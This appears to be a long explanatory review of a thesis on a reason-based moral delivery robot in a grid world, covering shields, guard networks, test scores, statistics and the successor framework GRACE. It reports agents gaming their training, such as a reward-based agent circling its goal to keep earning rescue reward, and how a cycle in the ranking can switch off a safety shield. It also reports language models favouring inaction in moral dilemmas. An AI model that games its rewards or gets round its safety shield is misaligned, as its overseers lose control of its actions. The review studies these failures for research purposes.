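The rescue network is less independent than this suggests, at least if the judge ranks the bridge rule first. Suppose a person permanently blocks the near bridge, the far bridge is free, and someone is drowning on the other shore. A rescue network trained without a shield selects the move onto the near bridge. The bridge rule overrides that move, and the delivery network, which takes the free bridge into account, moves the robot a step towards it. The rescue network then selects a step back towards the near bridge. Since that step pushes nobody, the two duties no longer conflict, and the robot goes back. It could repeat these two steps until the drowning person dies. Dargasz's judge ranked rescue first, so her robot would push its way across instead.

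### What other work finds about shields in training

The results in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favour having the shield on during training. In one task, where an agent can slip into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept breaking the safety rule throughout. These comparisons use averages over five runs.

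However, an agent that trains with a shield may come to depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During training, shielded agents did better than unshielded ones. But every 10,000 steps, the researchers also tested each policy in 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the agents trained without a shield clearly did better and broke fewer safety rules, because only they had experienced the results of unsafe actions. The researchers narrowed this gap by giving the shielded agents a negative reward for each action the shield blocked.

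The delivery network on the bridge has a similar weakness. Its reward contains no penalty for pushing, so its safety depends entirely on the shield, and a cycle in the ranking can switch the shield off.

Keeping the shield on throughout can also prevent an agent from reaching its goal in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a task called Refuel, in which the shield sends the agent back to recharge before it can stray too far from a station. In very short episodes, an unshielded agent that risked running out of fuel often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent never did. The difference faded as the episodes grew longer. A delivery robot that waits for people may likewise miss a tight deadline, which most people would probably accept.

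### When the judge and the networks disagree about a duty

A robot can have the same rules and ranking as the judge and still do something the judge objects to. This can happen because the judge uses a fixed translation from duties into moves, which Dargasz designed to resemble what a person might expect, while the robot's networks learn the same duties from rewards that she wrote separately.

The judge's version of the bridge rule requires the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone is on it, and to stop if it is already there. The guard learns only to prevent collisions, so the robot walks onto an occupied bridge and stops just short of the person. This is enough in the simulation, because people follow fixed paths. The judge's version would be safer on a real bridge, where somebody might stumble or turn round.

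For the rescue rule, the judge checks whether the robot takes the shortest path to whoever fell in first. The network is rewarded when no one is left in the water, whatever the order of rescue, and it learns to save the nearest person first. Sometimes that is someone the robot has just pushed in on its way to somebody else. Dargasz finds this reasonable in the circumstances, and many people would say that the robot owes its own victim prompt help. But that obligation plays no part in the network's choice, and rescuing people in this order can result in a death.

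Suppose the person who fell in first has five steps left before drowning, and the robot could pull them out on its fourth move. Someone else has just fallen in on the opposite side, and the robot could pull them out on its second move. If it goes to the nearer person first, it can't reach the other until move 7, after they have drowned. If it follows the judge's order, it saves the first person on move 4 and the second on move 9, well within the second person's 15 steps. The network can't distinguish these cases because its input doesn't include how long each person has been in the water.

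More feedback of the same kind won't fix this, because the robot ignores complaints about a duty it already recognises, and its networks learn from rewards the judge can't influence.

Dargasz discusses several repairs:

- **A more specific duty.** The judge could teach a rule that says whom to rescue first. The robot would then need a network that learns to carry out this narrower duty.
- **Rewards from the judge's own rules.** This would work for her coded judge, but human judges have no such code to copy.
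- **Rewards from human feedback.** People would react to the robot's behaviour, and a program would learn from their reactions what reward to give. The judge would then shape the behaviour as well as the rules.
- **Rewards from a logical formula.** Designers could state the duty in linear temporal logic and derive the reward from it. This would probably make it harder for the robot to exploit the reward, and the robot might find better strategies than a person would think of.

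Human feedback seems the better choice for the order of rescues, where people disagree about what the duty is. But there is little reason to tie the robot to a human's idea of the fastest route to a person. Dargasz suggests starting with a formula and refining it with human feedback.

### Finding the part to retrain

When the robot misbehaves, the fault may lie in a rule, a reward or a network. People can read the reason theory directly, so it makes sense to check it first. The table draws on faults that Dargasz found or discusses. Some of them appear only after a trained robot moves to a changed map.

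| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a drowning person | Rescue rule missing | Correct the rules; train a rescue network if there is none |
| Pushes someone during a rescue | Rescue ranked above the bridge rule | Nothing, unless the judge wants a different ranking |
| Pushes someone when nobody is drowning, despite the bridge rule | Guard never learned about people at that spot | Guard network, then delivery network |
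| Stays at a blocked bridge although another is free | Delivery network trained without the current shield | Delivery network, with the shield on |
| Heads for the wrong place when someone falls in | Rescue network has memorised an old location | Rescue network |
| Recognises its duty but carries it out in a way the judge rejects | Reward and judge define the duty differently | The reward, then the network that uses it |

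The guard has to be in place before the delivery network is trained, because the network learns its routes around whatever the guard blocks. Dargasz warns that in a larger system it may be hard to work out which networks a change affects.

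## Running the tests and reading the scores

On most maps, Dargasz ran each trained agent through 1,000 test episodes and added up what happened. An episode ends when the robot delivers its package, or after 100 steps if it never gets there. She reports up to five totals:

- deliveries, with one point for each package that arrives
- pushes, with one point for each person the robot knocks into the water
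- rescues, with one point each time the robot pulls out the last person and leaves the water empty
- episodes in which at least one person fell or was pushed into the water
- conflicts, meaning how often the reason-based agent found that its duties were incompatible

These totals don't measure time or count deaths. A robot that delivers on move 10 gets the same point as one that delivers on move 90, although the job is to deliver as fast as possible. Subtracting the number of rescues from the number of episodes with someone in the water gives an estimate of deaths, but it is inexact when two people are in the water at once, because the robot gets a single point for rescuing both.

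### The standard dilemma

The first test map has one bridge, a person who crosses it, and another who walks along the southern shore and falls into the water at a fixed spot. Every collision on the bridge knocks the person into the water, and anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps.

Before counting results, Dargasz placed the reason-based agent in particular states and displayed its reasoning. With someone on the next bridge square and nobody in the water, it recognised only the duty not to push, and stood still for a step. With someone in the water and the bridge clear, it went to the rescue. When the two duties conflicted, it recognised only the duty to rescue and moved ahead. The agent had therefore learned both rules and its judge's ranking of them.

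The totals for 1,000 episodes were:

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pushes | 44 | 0 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Conflicts detected | 44 | does not apply |

The reason-based agent's 44 pushes match the 44 episodes in which it detected a conflict. It pushed people only when its ranking required it, and its guard network otherwise prevented it from pushing anyone.

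The reward-based agent pushed nobody because waiting barely reduced its reward on this map. Suppose the robot can reach the drowning person on move 8 by hurrying across the bridge, or on move 9 by first letting the other person pass. The drowning person survives either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting lowers the reward for the rescue from $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$ to $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$, a loss of about 0.05, whereas the penalty for a push is 1. The agent never received the 15-step limit as an input, but its rewards in training depended on that limit, and it learned to stand still until the bridge was free.

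The reward-based agent's 874 rescues and the reason-based agent's 631 are not comparable, because people fell in more often in the reward-based agent's episodes. Both agents rescued people in every episode in which someone was in the water. The reward-based agent had learned where the person on the shore would fall in, so it walked there, waited for the accident, pulled the person out and only then made its delivery. The reason-based agent has no duty to rescue anyone until somebody is in the water, so it carried on with its job and often finished, ending the episode, before anyone fell in.

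Some of those people would presumably have drowned if the simulation had continued after the delivery, because anyone who reaches the dangerous spot on this map falls in, and the robot would already have gone. Dargasz regards the reward-based agent's anticipation as overfitting, which means learning details of the training world that won't hold elsewhere. That is a fair worry if the dangerous spot is an accident of this map, but if people really do keep falling in at one place, it is useful for a robot to learn that.

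### Would a ranking excuse the pushes?

One might defend the 44 pushes by pointing out that the reason-based agent's judge had put rescue first. There is a way to check how far this defence goes. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small grid worlds based on trolley problems and a score for how well an agent respects a ranked list of norms. They give the agent a mark $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for each norm and combine the marks as

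$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j\Big).$$

Here norm 1 ranks highest and norm $k$ lowest, and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a mark that should matter. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, norm 1 has a weight of 200 and norm 2 has a weight of 1.

In the standard dilemma, the reason-based agent scores 1 for rescuing and 0.956 for not pushing. Its total is about 0.9998 if rescue ranks first and about 0.956 if not pushing ranks first. The reward-based agent scores 1 under both rankings. Ranking rescue first makes the reason-based agent's pushes count for very little, but they still give it no advantage, because they saved nobody the reward-based agent would have lost. The pushes did get the robot to the drowning person slightly sooner. A judge who thinks every step the person spends in the water matters could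 prefer that, though few people would think the time saved justifies pushing somebody off a bridge.

Rosen and colleagues also found that agents trained on a suitable reward scored well on this kind of measure. They tested several standard learning methods, including two that learn under an explicit limit on moral costs. The agent trained on the task reward minus the moral cost did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking in their main results. In one scenario it scored 0.996, against 0.192 for an agent trained on the task alone. But an agent that moved at random scored 0.955 there, so a high moral score means little without a baseline. Dargasz compares her two moral agents only with each other. Testing a plain delivery robot on the same map would have shown how many people get pushed when nothing prevents it.

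### When drowning and pushing depend on chance

Dargasz made the simulation random for her next tests. A collision knocked the person off the bridge with a probability of 0.5, and anyone in the water drowned with a fixed probability at each step. She did not retrain the reason-based agent, and she started every episode in the same hard case, with one person on the bridge and another drowning beyond it. The agent detected the conflict and rushed to rescue the drowning person in all 1,000 episodes of each test.

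| Chance of drowning per step | Deliveries | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 1,000 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

(The thesis prints 0.1 for the second test too, but discusses it as 0.11.)

The agent behaved the same way each time because its ranking was fixed, and only the results changed. At 0.3, it failed in more than half of the rescues and still pushed somebody nearly half the time. It also delivered its package in every episode, including the ones where somebody died.

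Some of the difference between the rows is due to chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an average, $\text{SE} = s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the results and $N$ is the number of results. For a rescue rate of 76.1 per cent over 1,000 episodes, the standard error is 1.35 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 73.5 to 78.7 per cent. For the second test, the interval is 69.1 to 74.7 per cent.

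The three rescue scores are consistent with one another. If the person must survive $n$ steps, with a probability $p$ of drowning at each, the rescue rate should be $(1-p)^n$. The first row implies an $n$ of about 2.6, which predicts 739 rescues at 0.11 and 397 at 0.3. The actual scores of 719 and 413 are close enough for chance to explain the differences. The average $n$ isn't a whole number, perhaps because in some episodes the robot stops to pull out someone it pushed in, which delays the rescue.

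The number of pushes fits less well. If the robot had collided with the person in all 3,000 episodes, there should have been about 1,500 pushes, give or take 55, but the thesis reports 1,364. Some episodes may have had no collision, but the scores aren't enough to tell. The settings are also unclear. The appendix lists a larger map with three bridges for these tests, while according to the text, nothing had changed except the added randomness.

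### To wait or to rush

These scores show what happened when the robot rushed. They can also give a rough idea of what would have happened if it had waited, under three assumptions. The bridge clears after one step, the chance of drowning stays the same at every step, and the rescue score reflects whether the first person survives. If $S$ is the rescue rate when the robot rushes, waiting one step reduces it to $(1-p)S$, so the added risk of drowning is

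$$S - (1-p)S = pS .$$

| Chance of drowning per step | Rescue rate if it rushes | Estimated rate if it waits | Added risk of drowning | Risk of a push if it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.761 | 0.685 | 0.076 | 0.456 |
| 0.11 | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.079 | 0.458 |
| 0.30 | 0.413 | 0.289 | 0.124 | 0.450 |

At a drowning probability of 0.1, rushing 100 times would save about eight more people and push about 46 into the water. Someone who judges by results would favour rushing only if they thought a push was less than one sixth as bad as a death. At a probability of 0.3, that limit rises to a little over a quarter.

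A person the robot pushes into the water may also drown. If that person has to survive just one step before the robot pulls them out, rushing adds about 0.046 to their risk of death at the lower drowning probability and 0.135 at the higher one, 0.3. The second figure exceeds the 0.124 that rushing adds to the first person's chance of survival. On these assumptions, at 0.3 the robot would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented, even if killing is treated as no worse than letting die.

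The assumption about the bridge matters most. If the robot had to wait three steps, the added risk of drowning would be about 0.21 at the lower probability and 0.27 at the higher. Rushing would then be easier to defend, but a robot that rushed would still push more people than it saved. The third assumption probably makes waiting look worse than it is. If pushing people slows down the rescue, the observed rates include that delay, which a robot that waited and pushed nobody would avoid.

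Dargasz worries that a reward-based agent might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11. By this estimate, that would not happen here with her own rewards of −1 for a push and +1 for a rescue. The gain from rushing, $p(1-p)^{2.6}$, never exceeds about 0.12, while the expected penalty for a push is about 0.45, so the best policy would be to wait at any drowning probability. The switch would come near 0.10 only if the reward for a rescue were about six times the penalty for a push. An agent with those rewards would go back to waiting above a drowning probability of roughly 0.5, because the person would probably die whatever it did. These figures leave out discounting, which would shift the thresholds somewhat. A sudden change is therefore possible, but designers who know the risks can calculate where it would occur.

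She could not test this on a trained agent, because the method for finding a large enough ethical weight works only in a world without randomness. She suggests that future work compare her agent with one trained by a different multi-objective method.

Another question is whether the moral judge should see scores like these. Dargasz's defence of the rescue-first ranking assumes that the judge doesn't know the risks of a push or a drowning, but anyone who reads the table can estimate them. She considers this a problem when the probabilities are peculiar to one simulation, because the judge might tune the ranking to an artificial world. She thinks the scores should inform the judge if the probabilities come from real statistics, which is surely the case that matters for a robot meant for use. A judge who learned that rushing pushes six people for every one it saves, and still taught the same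 ranking, could no longer defend it by saying the risks were unknown.

### Moving the dangerous spot

A delivery robot will eventually encounter a place it wasn't trained for. To test how the agents would handle this, Dargasz trained both on a map with two bridges and a dangerous spot on the southern shore, then moved the spot to the upper end of the right bridge. She tested each agent before the move, after the move, and after retraining.

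| Agent | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues | Episodes with someone in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, original map | 1,000 | 17 | 536 | 537 |
| Reason-based, spot moved | 1,000 | 0 | 99 | 396 |
| Reason-based, new rescue network | 1,000 | 0 | 417 | 396 |
| Reward-based, original map | 1,000 | 0 | 877 | 877 |
| Reward-based, spot moved | 1,000 | 7 | 61 | 791 |
| Reward-based, retrained | 1,000 | 0 | 817 | 817 |

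After the move, the reason-based agent rescued people in only 25 per cent of the episodes with someone in the water, and the reward-based agent in only 8 per cent. The reason-based agent still recognised that it had to rescue someone, but its rescue network led it to the old spot, where nobody was. Once the person had drowned, the duty lapsed and the delivery network took over again, so the agent made all 1,000 deliveries even though it let people die in about 300 episodes. If people in the water had never drowned, it might have stayed at the old spot until the episode ended.

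The reward-based agent had almost twice as many episodes with someone in the water. It may have been waiting at the old spot for an accident that now happened on the bridge, which would have given people more time to fall in before it made its delivery.

To repair the reason-based agent, Dargasz trained a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and kept everything else. The thesis reports 417 rescues in 396 episodes after this change, which is possible because an episode in which people fall in twice can earn two points. But 396 is also the count from before retraining, so it may be a copying mistake, though the repair clearly worked either way.

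The reward-based agent has only one network, so she recalculated its ethical weight and trained it again for 30,000 episodes. It then rescued people in all 817 episodes with someone in the water. The comparison favours the modular design. Even when trained from scratch, the reason-based agent needed only 10,000 episodes for its rescue and delivery networks, plus 50,000 single moves for the guard. But comparing the numbers of episodes exaggerates this advantage, and nobody tested how few episodes the reward-based agent needed.

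### Switching the blocked bridge

The blocked bridge is a harder test of partial retraining. Dargasz tested two agents trained on the same map, a reason-based agent that had trained with its shield on and a reward-based agent. Both used the right bridge, which was free. She then moved the person from the left bridge to the right one.

| Agent | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, left bridge blocked | 1,000 | 0 |
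| Reason-based, right bridge blocked | 1,000 | 438 |
| Reason-based, new guard network | 586 | 0 |
| Reason-based, new guard and delivery networks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-based, left bridge blocked | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-based, right bridge blocked | 477 | 195 |
| Reward-based, retrained | 1,000 | 0 |

The reason-based agent kept using the right bridge and pushed the person off 438 times. It had the bridge rule, and the simulator signalled that somebody was on the bridge, so its reasoning produced the correct duty. But the guard network's training had included no cases of a person standing there, and it did not detect the danger.

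The original robot probably pushed the person in more than 438 of every 1,000 crossings, because the 1,000 episodes include some in which it started on the southern shore and didn't need a bridge. After the guard was replaced, the robot failed to deliver in 414 episodes because it still headed for the right bridge, where the new guard stopped it. (Dargasz reports that it ended up wandering into the water.) The numbers of failures and pushes are close enough to suggest that both came from the same kind of start. If so, the original robot pushed the person nearly every time it had to cross.

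The conflict count helps to find the cause. In the standard dilemma, the agent pushed 44 people and detected 44 conflicts, which is consistent with its ranking requiring the pushes. Here it pushed 438 people and detected no conflict, so the ranking can't have caused the pushes and the fault had to be in a network. The reward-based agent's 195 pushes can't be traced this way, because it keeps no record of duties. It pushed fewer people, but it also failed to deliver in more than half of the episodes, so the lower count doesn't make it the safer robot.

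Replacing the guard stopped the pushes, and the robot reached its goal every time once its delivery network had been retrained under the new shield. Only the rescue network stayed the same, and nobody on this map started in the water, so Dargasz in effect had to retrain everything the robot needed for the task. The modular design saves work only when a change affects one network and leaves the others valid, as moving the dangerous spot did.

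She points out that training on a varied enough set of maps could have prepared the networks for such changes. Both experiments therefore mainly show that networks trained on one map may memorise it. It is an open question whether the reason-based agent would still have an advantage after varied training.

### Delivering on the way

Another map tests how strictly the agents put morality before their job. Dargasz placed a person in the water who cannot climb out but will never drown. The robot can reach them by the shortest route, along the northern shore, or by a slightly longer one along the southern shore that passes its delivery point. For this map she reports the routes the agents took but no totals.

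Both agents took the shortest route. The reason-based agent's rescue network does not take the package into account, and the other agent's ethical weight makes even a small delay in the rescue count for more than the delivery.

Many people would let the robot drop off its package on the way when a short delay puts nobody in danger, and Dargasz thinks this longer route is probably permissible. Neither agent can learn this from its current training. She doesn't present this as a defect of one method, since both were designed to put moral duties first.

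When Dargasz placed the reward-based agent right next to its goal, it walked around the goal square to avoid delivering. In training, a delivery had always ended the episode, and with it any chance of a reward for the rescue. A real delivery robot could make the delivery and then help. The reason-based agent didn't avoid the square, because the episodes for its rescue network had continued until everyone was out of the water. Dargasz rightly blames the training set-up for this difference, which a designer could remove by letting episodes continue after a delivery.

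### A larger map

Dargasz also trained the reason-based agent on the larger map with three bridges and four moving people, who could survive for 20 steps in the water. The rescue and delivery networks each trained for 5,000 episodes and the guard for 100,000 single moves. The usual 100 episodes with the moral judge followed.

The agent made 1,000 deliveries. It detected 40 conflicts and pushed 40 people, so the pattern from the standard dilemma held. A total of 602 people fell into the water, in 577 episodes. The agent earned 568 points for rescues, a rescue rate of about 98 per cent by episode. These figures don't show how many people died, because one point can stand for more than one person saved.

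Dargasz didn't test a reward-based agent on this map, because the search for a sufficient ethical weight had run out of time. Each additional person multiplies the number of possible states. If everyone could be in ten places, two people would give 100 combinations and four would give 10,000. But the failed search doesn't show that a reward-based agent would behave badly there. Dargasz could have guessed a weight, trained the agent without a guarantee and compared the scores.

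### One trained agent per map

A thousand episodes sounds like strong evidence, and for some questions it is. Suppose an agent succeeds in all $n$ trials. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a probability from yes-or-no results, then puts the true success rate, with 95 per cent confidence, between

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 .$$

The lower limit for the reason-based agent's 631 successes in the standard dilemma is 99.4 per cent. The reward-based agent made no pushes in 1,000 episodes, which by the same reasoning is compatible with a true rate of up to about four in a thousand.

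These intervals apply only to one finished agent and don't show how results would vary if somebody trained it again. Training depends on chance, such as the network's initial values and the moves the robot happens to try. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so a new seed means a new training run. Dargasz reports a single score for each agent and test, with no repeated training runs and no intervals. When estimating whether another agent trained this way would also succeed, $n$ is 1, and the lower limit falls to about 21 per cent.

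Current practice can be much stricter. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares learning methods over 50 training seeds each. When all 50 succeed, the Wilson interval for a new seed's chance of success is 92.9 to 100 per cent. But research on moral agents still commonly uses few runs. Rosen and colleagues used three seeds for their error bars and, by default, 100 test episodes per evaluation.

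*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how much a seed can affect results. The researchers trained the same program ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, they would have appeared to come from two different methods.

There is no agreed number of seeds that is always enough. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number based on how much risk of a wrong conclusion researchers will accept. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals whenever there are only a few runs. It found that single averages on a set of Atari games could lead to quite different conclusions from a fuller analysis. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking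 in reinforcement learning, sets a minimum of 100 seeds for trustworthy intervals when researchers compare several algorithms across several environments.

These doubts affect some of the bridge results more than others. The reason-based agent pushes people in conflicts because of its ranking, and a new seed would hardly change that. The number of maps is also somewhat reassuring. Every agent that had trained appropriately for its map delivered every package, and the rescue scores were nearly perfect wherever they were reported. The comparisons after a change of map are much weaker. With another seed, the rescue network might not have memorised the old spot so thoroughly, or the reward-based agent might have pushed more people than the reason-based one.

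Some tests also contain fewer independent trials than episodes. When Dargasz compared training with and without the shield at the blocked left bridge, every episode began from the same position on a map where nothing is random. Unless the program sometimes chose moves at random, each total counts the same journey a thousand times.

The agents also differed in ways that more seeds would not correct. The reason-based agent used convolutional networks, which process the map as a grid, while the reward-based agent used ordinary feed-forward networks. The two agents also trained for different numbers of episodes. Either difference might affect how well an agent handles a changed map, whatever its approach to morality. A fairer test would give both agents the same type of network and similar amounts of training.

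Averages also hide rare harms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that tests of safety-critical systems report the worst cases as well. The reason-based agent pushed an average of 0.044 people per episode across all episodes of the standard dilemma. In the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which contain all 44 pushes, the average was 0.88. The second figure better shows how the agent behaves when duties conflict, which is what the test was built to examine.

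Dargasz released her code in January 2026, so other researchers could repeat the experiments. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, including Dargasz and Baum, cite that release in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, which presents GRACE, their more general version of the reason-based design. They describe the bridge robot as a proof of concept and plan a fuller evaluation of how much performance an agent loses through moral guidance, how reliably it keeps to its norms in new situations, and how well it learns from real human overseers.

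## Replacing the given labels with perception and language

In the bridge world, the simulator gives the agent labels for whether someone is on the bridge or in the water, and these labels are always correct. A real delivery robot would have only camera images and sound, so its designers would need a detector that turns these signals into labels. They would also need a way to turn duties into actions in a world with more than six moves, and a moral judge with enough time to watch the robot at work.

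### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of drowning people and everything behind it is perfect. The robot knows the rescue rule, ranks it as its judge would, and reaches everyone it sets out to save. If the detector misses someone, the label $D$ never appears among the robot's facts. Nothing triggers the rescue rule, and the robot carries on with its delivery. The chance that it rescues a drowning person is

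$$P(\text{rescue}) = (1-m)\,q = 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95,$$

where $m$ is the miss rate and $q$ is the chance of success once the robot has noticed the person. Better rules and more training can only raise $q$, which is already 1. In the standard dilemma, the reason-based agent rescued people in all 631 episodes with someone in the water. With this detector it would have ignored people in about 32 of them.

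That assumes the 5 per cent applies to each person. If it applies to each camera image and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the same person three times in a row is about one in 8,000, so a miss would usually just make the robot start a step or two late. But if the detector fails for a lasting reason, such as darkness, more images hardly help.

False alarms can be worse than misses. Suppose someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water. With correct labels, the agent waits for the person to leave and then crosses safely. If the detector mistakes a branch floating near the far shore for a person, the agent's facts become $\{B, D, \neg(\text{spare} \wedge \text{rescue})\}$, which is the hard case. An agent that ranks rescue first then pushes the person on the bridge into the river, even though nobody needs rescuing.

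The share of pushes that are needless depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose the robot finds someone blocking the bridge 1,000 times, and in 50 of those cases somebody is drowning on the far side. If the detector misses 5 per cent of the real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases, the robot pushes about 47 or 48 people when somebody is drowning and the same number when nobody is. With only 10 real emergencies, more than four in five pushes are needless.

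Designers can demand stronger evidence before the detector reports a drowning, but then it will miss more of them. They can also use different thresholds for different actions. Walking over to look has little downside when the bridge is clear, but pushing someone should require near certainty. The reason theory could have one label for "someone may be drowning" and another for "someone is almost certainly drowning", and rank only the rule for the second above the bridge rule.

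A false alarm can also damage what the agent has learned. The judge sees a push and nobody in the water, and reports (spare, $B$). With the learning algorithm that Dargasz used, this creates the kind of cycle in the ranking that cancels both duties in the next real conflict. A miss is easier to diagnose, because the judge's complaint, (rescue, $D$), contains a fact the agent had not recorded. After a false alarm, the judge mentions only the person on the bridge, whom the agent had seen. For the agent to find such mistakes, judges would have to list all the relevant facts they see.

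### GRACE, the successor to the bridge robot

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues presented in 2026, can enclose almost any AI agent, including a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. GRACE has three modules, which act in turn:

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o), \qquad a' = \text{Decide}(\Phi, o), \qquad a = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o).$$

The moral module takes the observation $o$ and derives $\Phi$, the set of permissible kinds of behaviour. The decision-making module contains the original agent and proposes an action $a'$. The guard checks this action and allows or blocks it. A moral advisor acts as the moral judge and corrects the system case by case.

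Rules in GRACE have placeholders, so "If $X$ is private, protect $X$" can apply to a name, an address or an illness. The moral module has to find these instances in what it observes. A bridge robot with such rules could have a separate duty to each of two drowning people. It still couldn't use the ranking to decide whom to save first, because GRACE doesn't rank instances of the same rule against each other.

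Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant, which they say is not an endorsement of using AI this way. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private, and the assistant does nothing because it cannot alert anyone effectively without disclosing that location. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a third rule to report such risks and ranks it above the rule about private data.

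Later the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule overrides the rule about private data but isn't ranked against the rule about wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the wish, and the decision-making module chooses. The bridge robot would have chosen at random. In GRACE, the agent may consider how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work, but also which option better serves its job. That is reasonable for a therapist, whose job is to help the patient, but a delivery robot with no ranking would always push, because pushing gets the package there sooner.

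The example also needs more perception than the bridge does. To handle the second message, the module must recognise private data, a wish and a foreseeable harm. If it recognises each correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right in $0.95^3 \approx 86$ per cent of cases. If it misses the harm, the other two rules agree and the assistant does nothing. Jahn and colleagues require the module to reason with explicit logic, but they don't specify how it extracts the facts from the patient's words.

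Turning duties into actions is also difficult, because a language model acts by producing the next piece of a word, and nobody has a moral reason to produce one piece rather than another. Moral reasons apply to descriptions of actions, such as "protect the patient's privacy". Jahn and colleagues draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. GRACE defines each kind of behaviour as a logical formula that a whole course of action either satisfies or doesn't. The guard must then judge whether a single step belongs to a course that satisfies the formula. For instance, if the assistant proposes a phone call to report the danger, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. When outcomes are uncertain, the guard's judgement may only be a probability.

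Their paper contains no measurements. Dargasz has released a first implementation for language models alongside her bridge code, which shows that the design can be built, but nobody has published how often such an assistant recognises the right facts.

### Logic with a learned front end

Other systems split the work between learning and logic differently. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, describes a common design in which a language model translates a text into a symbolic program and a separate solver runs it. It cites work by Jurayj and colleagues (2026) in which adding a solver improved reasoning about statutes. For the bridge, the model might translate "a woman is shouting for help in the river" into $D$, and the solver would derive the duty. The solver guarantees that the duty follows from the label, but it does not check the label itself, so if the model also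 translates "a man is swimming under the bridge" into $D$, the solver will derive a duty to rescue him.

Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, had no such logic at first. Jahn and colleagues report that it predicted people's judgments accurately but had systematic biases. They cite a 2025 paper reporting that adding symbolic moral reasoning made Delphi more consistent and more robust against cases designed to make it fail.

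*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes AJAR, a framework in which the symbolic part judges the agent's actions. Each moral value has its own judging program, which takes a preprocessed version of the state and weighs arguments that the agent's last action was moral or immoral by that value. The framework combines the verdicts into a reward, from which the agent learns. The programs judge every action without a human present, but someone has to write the arguments, and the preprocessing has to supply correct facts. As with other combined rewards, the total doesn't show the agent which value it violated.

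### Language models as moral judges

Dargasz's 100 feedback episodes can last up to 100 steps each, so a judge might have to assess as many as 10,000 actions to teach two rules. That is easy for a coded judge but not for a person. A language model could assess any situation that can be put into words, and could state its objection as a duty and a reason. But it would have to give the same verdict on the same case regardless of the wording.

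*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on this point. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four experiments. The first put 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation to four models and 285 people in the United States. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both tendencies persisted in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third, with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

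The fourth experiment examined the source of these biases. A version of the model Llama 3.1 that its developers had tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that tuning did not. Learning from human text therefore doesn't seem to make the bias towards inaction unavoidable.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured the preference for inaction with 218 dilemmas, each in two frames. In one frame something will happen only if the decision-maker starts it, and in the other it will happen unless the decision-maker stops it. On the bridge, the robot might be waiting for permission to push its way across, or might be about to do so unless someone intervenes. Answering "no" to "Will you tell it to go?" spares the person on the bridge. Answering "no" to "Will you stop it?" lets the robot push them. Lee and colleagues call "no" in both frames omission bias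 and "yes" in both action bias. They count the other two combinations as consistent, because these favour the same outcome in both frames. Results for nine of their 13 models were:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
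| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

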